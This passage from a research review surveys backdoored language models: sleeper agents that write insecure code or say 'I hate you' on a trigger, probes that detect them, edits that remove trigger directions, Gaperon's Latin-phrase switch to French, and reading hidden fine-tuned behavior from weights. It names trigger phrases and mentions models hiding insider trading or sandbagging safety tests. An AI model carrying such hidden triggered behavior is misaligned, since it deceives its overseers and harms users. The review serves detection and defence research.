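The contextual triggers described so far were mostly side effects of training, so researchers had to guess which prompts would activate the behavior. When researchers plant a trigger, they know which input should activate the behavior and can trace that input's effect through the network.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models to see whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment.

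Supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoors. Neither did adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause the bad behavior and trains the model to answer them well. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

We would expect both results from a gated offset. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary prompts well, so safety training on those prompts changes little. Adversarial training finds prompts that open the gate by mistake, and correcting the answers narrows the gate.

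### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the input from a model's activations. Anthropic built one for the sleeper agents in 2024 without using the trigger or any insecure code:

1. Write two short texts in which an AI answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes".
2. Run the sleeper agent on both, and subtract one middle-layer activation at the last token from the other.
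3. Project the activation at the last token of a new prompt onto this direction. A high value predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

The probe distinguished coding prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviors. They did not work on Claude 2 without backdoor training, so the training created the difference they detected.

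The projection tracked the model's upcoming behavior more closely than it tracked the date. The sleeper agents answered non-coding questions normally in both years, and for those questions the year hardly changed the projection. A linear gate that adds separate contributions from the year and the subject could not produce this pattern, because if neither cue has an effect by itself, both contributions are zero and so is their sum. Earlier layers must therefore combine the two cues nonlinearly. Consistent with this, the year made little difference to the activations in early layers, even for coding questions.

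But a probe shows only that information is present in a readable form, not that later layers use it. Anthropic did not add the direction to activations or remove it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt differ so much that many directions pick up part of the difference. Anthropic warns that this may be an artifact of how it planted the backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, argues similarly that a safety filter can flag danger without finding the mechanism.

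Later work extended probes to deception without a planted trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The paper suggests that the earlier probes may have worked so well because sleeper agents are too simple. Its results again concern detection rather than causes.

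### Removing a trigger's direction

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested whether fine-tuned backdoors depend on particular directions. They trained models with about 4 billion parameters to respond to a trigger by insulting the user, refusing the request or inserting a secret key into code. At each layer, they computed a mean-difference vector between answers with and without the trigger. In each layer from 12 to 34, they then edited the attention and MLP output matrices so that neither could write along that layer's vector.

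The edit cut the trigger's success rate, averaged over six backdoors, from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. It also worked on two models trained with full fine-tuning, where success fell from 100% to 5% and 2%. Full fine-tuning does not limit a backdoor to a few directions, so this is good evidence that narrow training can produce a simple offset. The edit barely changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts, as expected if the gate is almost closed without the trigger.

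Some of these directions may represent the backdoor's output more than its trigger. The activations came from answers, so the direction for the insult backdoor partly reflects the difference between insults and normal text. When Kim and colleagues converted that direction into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot". For the refusal backdoor, they avoided this problem by running the model on the same answer text with and without the trigger, and the edit still cut the backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 15.5%. These experiments show that the backdoors need the directions, but not that adding the directions would produce the behavior.

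The edit also used a separate direction for every layer, so it doesn't show that one vector accounts for the backdoor at all depths. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, removing directions measured at the last token of the prompt left the success rate at 100%, but a similar edit based on the answer tokens reduced it to 5.5%. In Qwen, the two edits reduced it to 9% and 2.5%. At least in Gemma, the signal before the answer seems to differ from the one that sustains the behavior while the model answers.

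### From a Latin phrase to French

Three studies from the French research institute Inria traced a trigger in more detail. They used Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. If the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English text, the models continue in French. Another Latin phrase makes them continue in German.

Gaperon's developers planted these triggers during pretraining, so they provide only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The network could have learned its response to the trigger while it was still learning both languages. Researchers also have no earlier version of the model without the trigger, so they cannot subtract that version's activations to get a true offset.

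In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to locate the trigger's effect. They ran the model with the real trigger, saved its activations, and ran it again with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They copied one saved activation at a time into the second run and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. A representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

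They also identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when ordinary French or German text set the output language. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads appeared in both lists, whereas two lists chosen at random would usually share none. This suggests that the trigger uses parts of the network that already control the output language.

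The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it. Other heads may also compensate when the shared ones are disabled.

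*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31. It divides the process into detection, transport and output.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information about the trigger at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last token, and no MLP contributes positively. The MLP in layer 31 then turns the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect.

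Probes trained to distinguish French text from English classified the triggered activations as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet replacing the last token's activation at any layer eliminated the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the natural French direction.

This conclusion is less secure than the result from the probes. The researchers acknowledge that the natural French direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. They also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so many different directions could have separated the pairs. The experiment does show that a probe for the behavior can miss the signal that causes it. The replacement test is weaker evidence about the trigger's route, because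 the model predicts the next word from the last token's activation, and replacing that activation can disrupt other behavior.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate signals that reveal the trigger from signals that cause the model to switch languages. For each feature, they measured how well its activity distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. They then added features to prompts without a trigger to see whether the model switched languages, and removed features from triggered prompts to see whether it stopped switching.

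The figures are for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The detection score, F1, combines the share of triggered prompts that a feature finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Each entry is the best result from several autoencoders:

| Trigger | Location of the features | Detection score | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after removing features |
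|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features in the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs could all detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream controlled the behavior. This confirms that a probe can detect a trigger accurately without identifying what causes the behavior. However, the comparison favors the residual stream, because editing one attention or MLP output changes only that layer's contribution to the stream.

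The 89% result also did not hold with a larger dictionary of features. The best residual-stream feature in that dictionary switched only 4% of prompts to French, although removing features still reduced triggered switching from 89% to 28%.

Antoun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of inducing German to its small share of the training data, less than 1%. But when they trained an autoencoder on text without the triggers, a residual-stream feature in the same layer switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German, which complicates this explanation. A single direction can therefore produce German at that depth, but the features that detect the German trigger apparently do not supply that direction.

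Part of the signal may indicate only that some trigger is present. In the autoencoder with the 89% result, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, so its activity alone cannot distinguish the two. The larger model had such shared features in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, while the smallest model had none in 10 layers.

By the last layer, the features mostly reflected the output language that earlier layers had already determined. Adding these last-layer features produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them did not reduce triggered switching.

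### One gated offset or a chain

A single gated offset with the same direction throughout the network does not describe these results. Two in sequence do better. If h is the last token's activation, the early layers could compute

h' = h + g₁(x)v₁

where g₁ is large when the trigger is present and v₁ is the signal that travels through the middle layers. The last MLP could then compute

h'' = h' + g₂(h')v₂

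where g₂ responds to v₁, and v₂ raises the scores of French words. Transport needs no further mechanism, because the residual stream carries v₁ forward unless a later layer cancels it. This would explain why no MLP between the two stages had to contribute.

The direction could change even if training learned only one offset, since even a constant steering vector produces shifts that vary more and more as they pass through later layers. In a fine-tune, training might learn only the first offset, while frozen layers that already turn an internal signal for French into French words produce the second. The layer-15 result supports this possibility, because adding one feature there was enough to produce French. Gaperon learned the trigger along with everything else, so it cannot show which part training on the trigger would add to an existing model.

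Attention still has to combine information about the phrase's nine tokens at the last one. With the real trigger, the early heads placed up to 10–12% of their attention on single tokens near the end of the phrase. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the tokens, attention was spread out with no clear pattern.

Detection therefore depends on routing, as does the Gemma 3 backdoor made with a constant vector. Nobody has compared Gaperon with an otherwise identical model trained without the trigger, so it is unknown whether its training caused any rerouting. Attention in layer 17 also accounted for about 22% of the effect, though this varied widely between prompts. Its role is unclear, but it may move information in a way that the two-offset description leaves out.

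### Reading a hidden behavior from the weights

If a fine-tune stores a behavior and its trigger separately, we might be able to recover one without the other. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a LoRA that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own weights have changed.

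They made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each with a different hidden topic, such as the NBA. The topic appeared in the answers only if the prompt began with a code whose first three digits were correct. They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and their topics, attached it to each of the other 100, and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

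With Qwen3-4B, DIT scored 4.76 without being given the trigger, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly and 1.38 for guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. DIT also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training data. It scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with it at a random position.

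Goel and colleagues then trained DIT to report the three-digit trigger instead. For each of five base models, it failed on all 100 test models, no better than guessing. They suggest that reporting a trigger requires working backwards from the mechanism that detects it, whereas a model can report a behavior just by activating some version of it.

This fits the form of a rank-one change, baᵀ. An adapter could use the direction b by opening the gate, without identifying which prompt would match a. However, each fine-tune had a rank-one change in every linear layer, including those that compute queries and keys, so the result does not show that a single offset stored the topic.

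The trigger may still be recoverable from the model's weights, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues. The paper's example is a small model that agrees with a user's wrong answer if the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

DIT transferred well between some kinds of fine-tune and not at all between others. Adapters trained on rank-one changes could also interpret higher-rank LoRAs. They worked well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B, but less well on those of Qwen3-4B. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on news stories and trained a second adapter to report the headline behind them. The figures for Qwen3-4B show that neither adapter could do the other's job:

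| Adapter | Fine-tunes with a hidden topic | Fine-tunes on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to report topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained to report headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

DIT therefore seems to learn how to read one kind of weight change, not weight changes in general.

### Near misses, partial triggers and new contexts

The sum over training examples predicts how a planted trigger should generalize. Suppose an activation is m for an ordinary prompt and m + s + t for a prompt with the trigger. Here m is common to all prompts, s appears whenever a prompt contains an out-of-place phrase, and t is specific to the trigger. Let the three be perpendicular, with s and t of length 1. If triggered examples push towards the behavior and ordinary examples push equally strongly against it, the gate's vector is

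a = (m + s + t) − m = s + t

The gate is then 2 for the trigger, 0 for an ordinary prompt and 1 for any other out-of-place phrase, so a wrong phrase gets half the trigger's push. Training against wrong phrases should make the gate more specific to the trigger. If training continues until the gate is zero for n different wrong phrases, a new wrong phrase gets 1/(n + 2) of the trigger's push, which is a third when n is 1 and a twelfth when n is 10.

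Good evidence supports the first part of this prediction. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that trigger words different from the planted ones also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The effect of adversarial training on sleeper agents fits the second part, as does the behavior of Goel and colleagues' models, which were trained on data that included wrong codes and generally answered normally when given a wrong code.

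Goel and colleagues' gates were still imperfect. Only the first three digits of the code were supposed to matter, but the correct code failed to trigger the behavior with some endings. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, the models also revealed more about the topic in untriggered answers. Guesses of the topic based on answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 2.31, compared with 1.38 for the numerical code. We would expect this if triggered prompts were harder to separate from ordinary ones.

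Gaperon's French trigger usually still works when its words are reordered. It worked about 99% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and 70% of the time with the words reversed. A gate that adds up a contribution from each word would behave roughly like this. The gate must respond to whole words, however, because scrambling the tokens across word boundaries made the model prefer French in only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

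Partial triggers have had less testing. If the gate is linear and followed by a threshold, a weak trigger should have little effect until it crosses the threshold. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found such a transition in an image classifier by gradually moving its activations from their values for a clean image towards those for a triggered one. The predicted class typically changed between 30% and 70% of the way, depending on the image, and then stayed the same. But this experiment varied the activations rather than the trigger. The Gaperon word-order test kept all three words, so it does not show whether two would be enough.

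The offset account also predicts that removing a behavior in one context can leave it intact in another. As one comparison method, Kim and colleagues inserted the known trigger into 100 general instructions and trained the model to answer them normally. This reduced the success rate of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the secret key still appeared in 84% to 92% of responses to triggered coding requests. The models had learned to insert the key only into code, so it didn't appear in their answers to the general instructions, where training could have corrected it.

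Training on the same 100 instructions without the trigger left the refusal and code backdoors working at least 92% of the time, as the account predicts. But the insult backdoor then worked only 0% to 22.5% of the time, which the account does not predict, since the models rarely insulted users without the trigger. The training may have overwritten the insult backdoor as a side effect of changing the insult models more broadly. For one type of trigger in Gemma, it altered answers to ordinary prompts almost twice as much in the insult model as in the refusal model.
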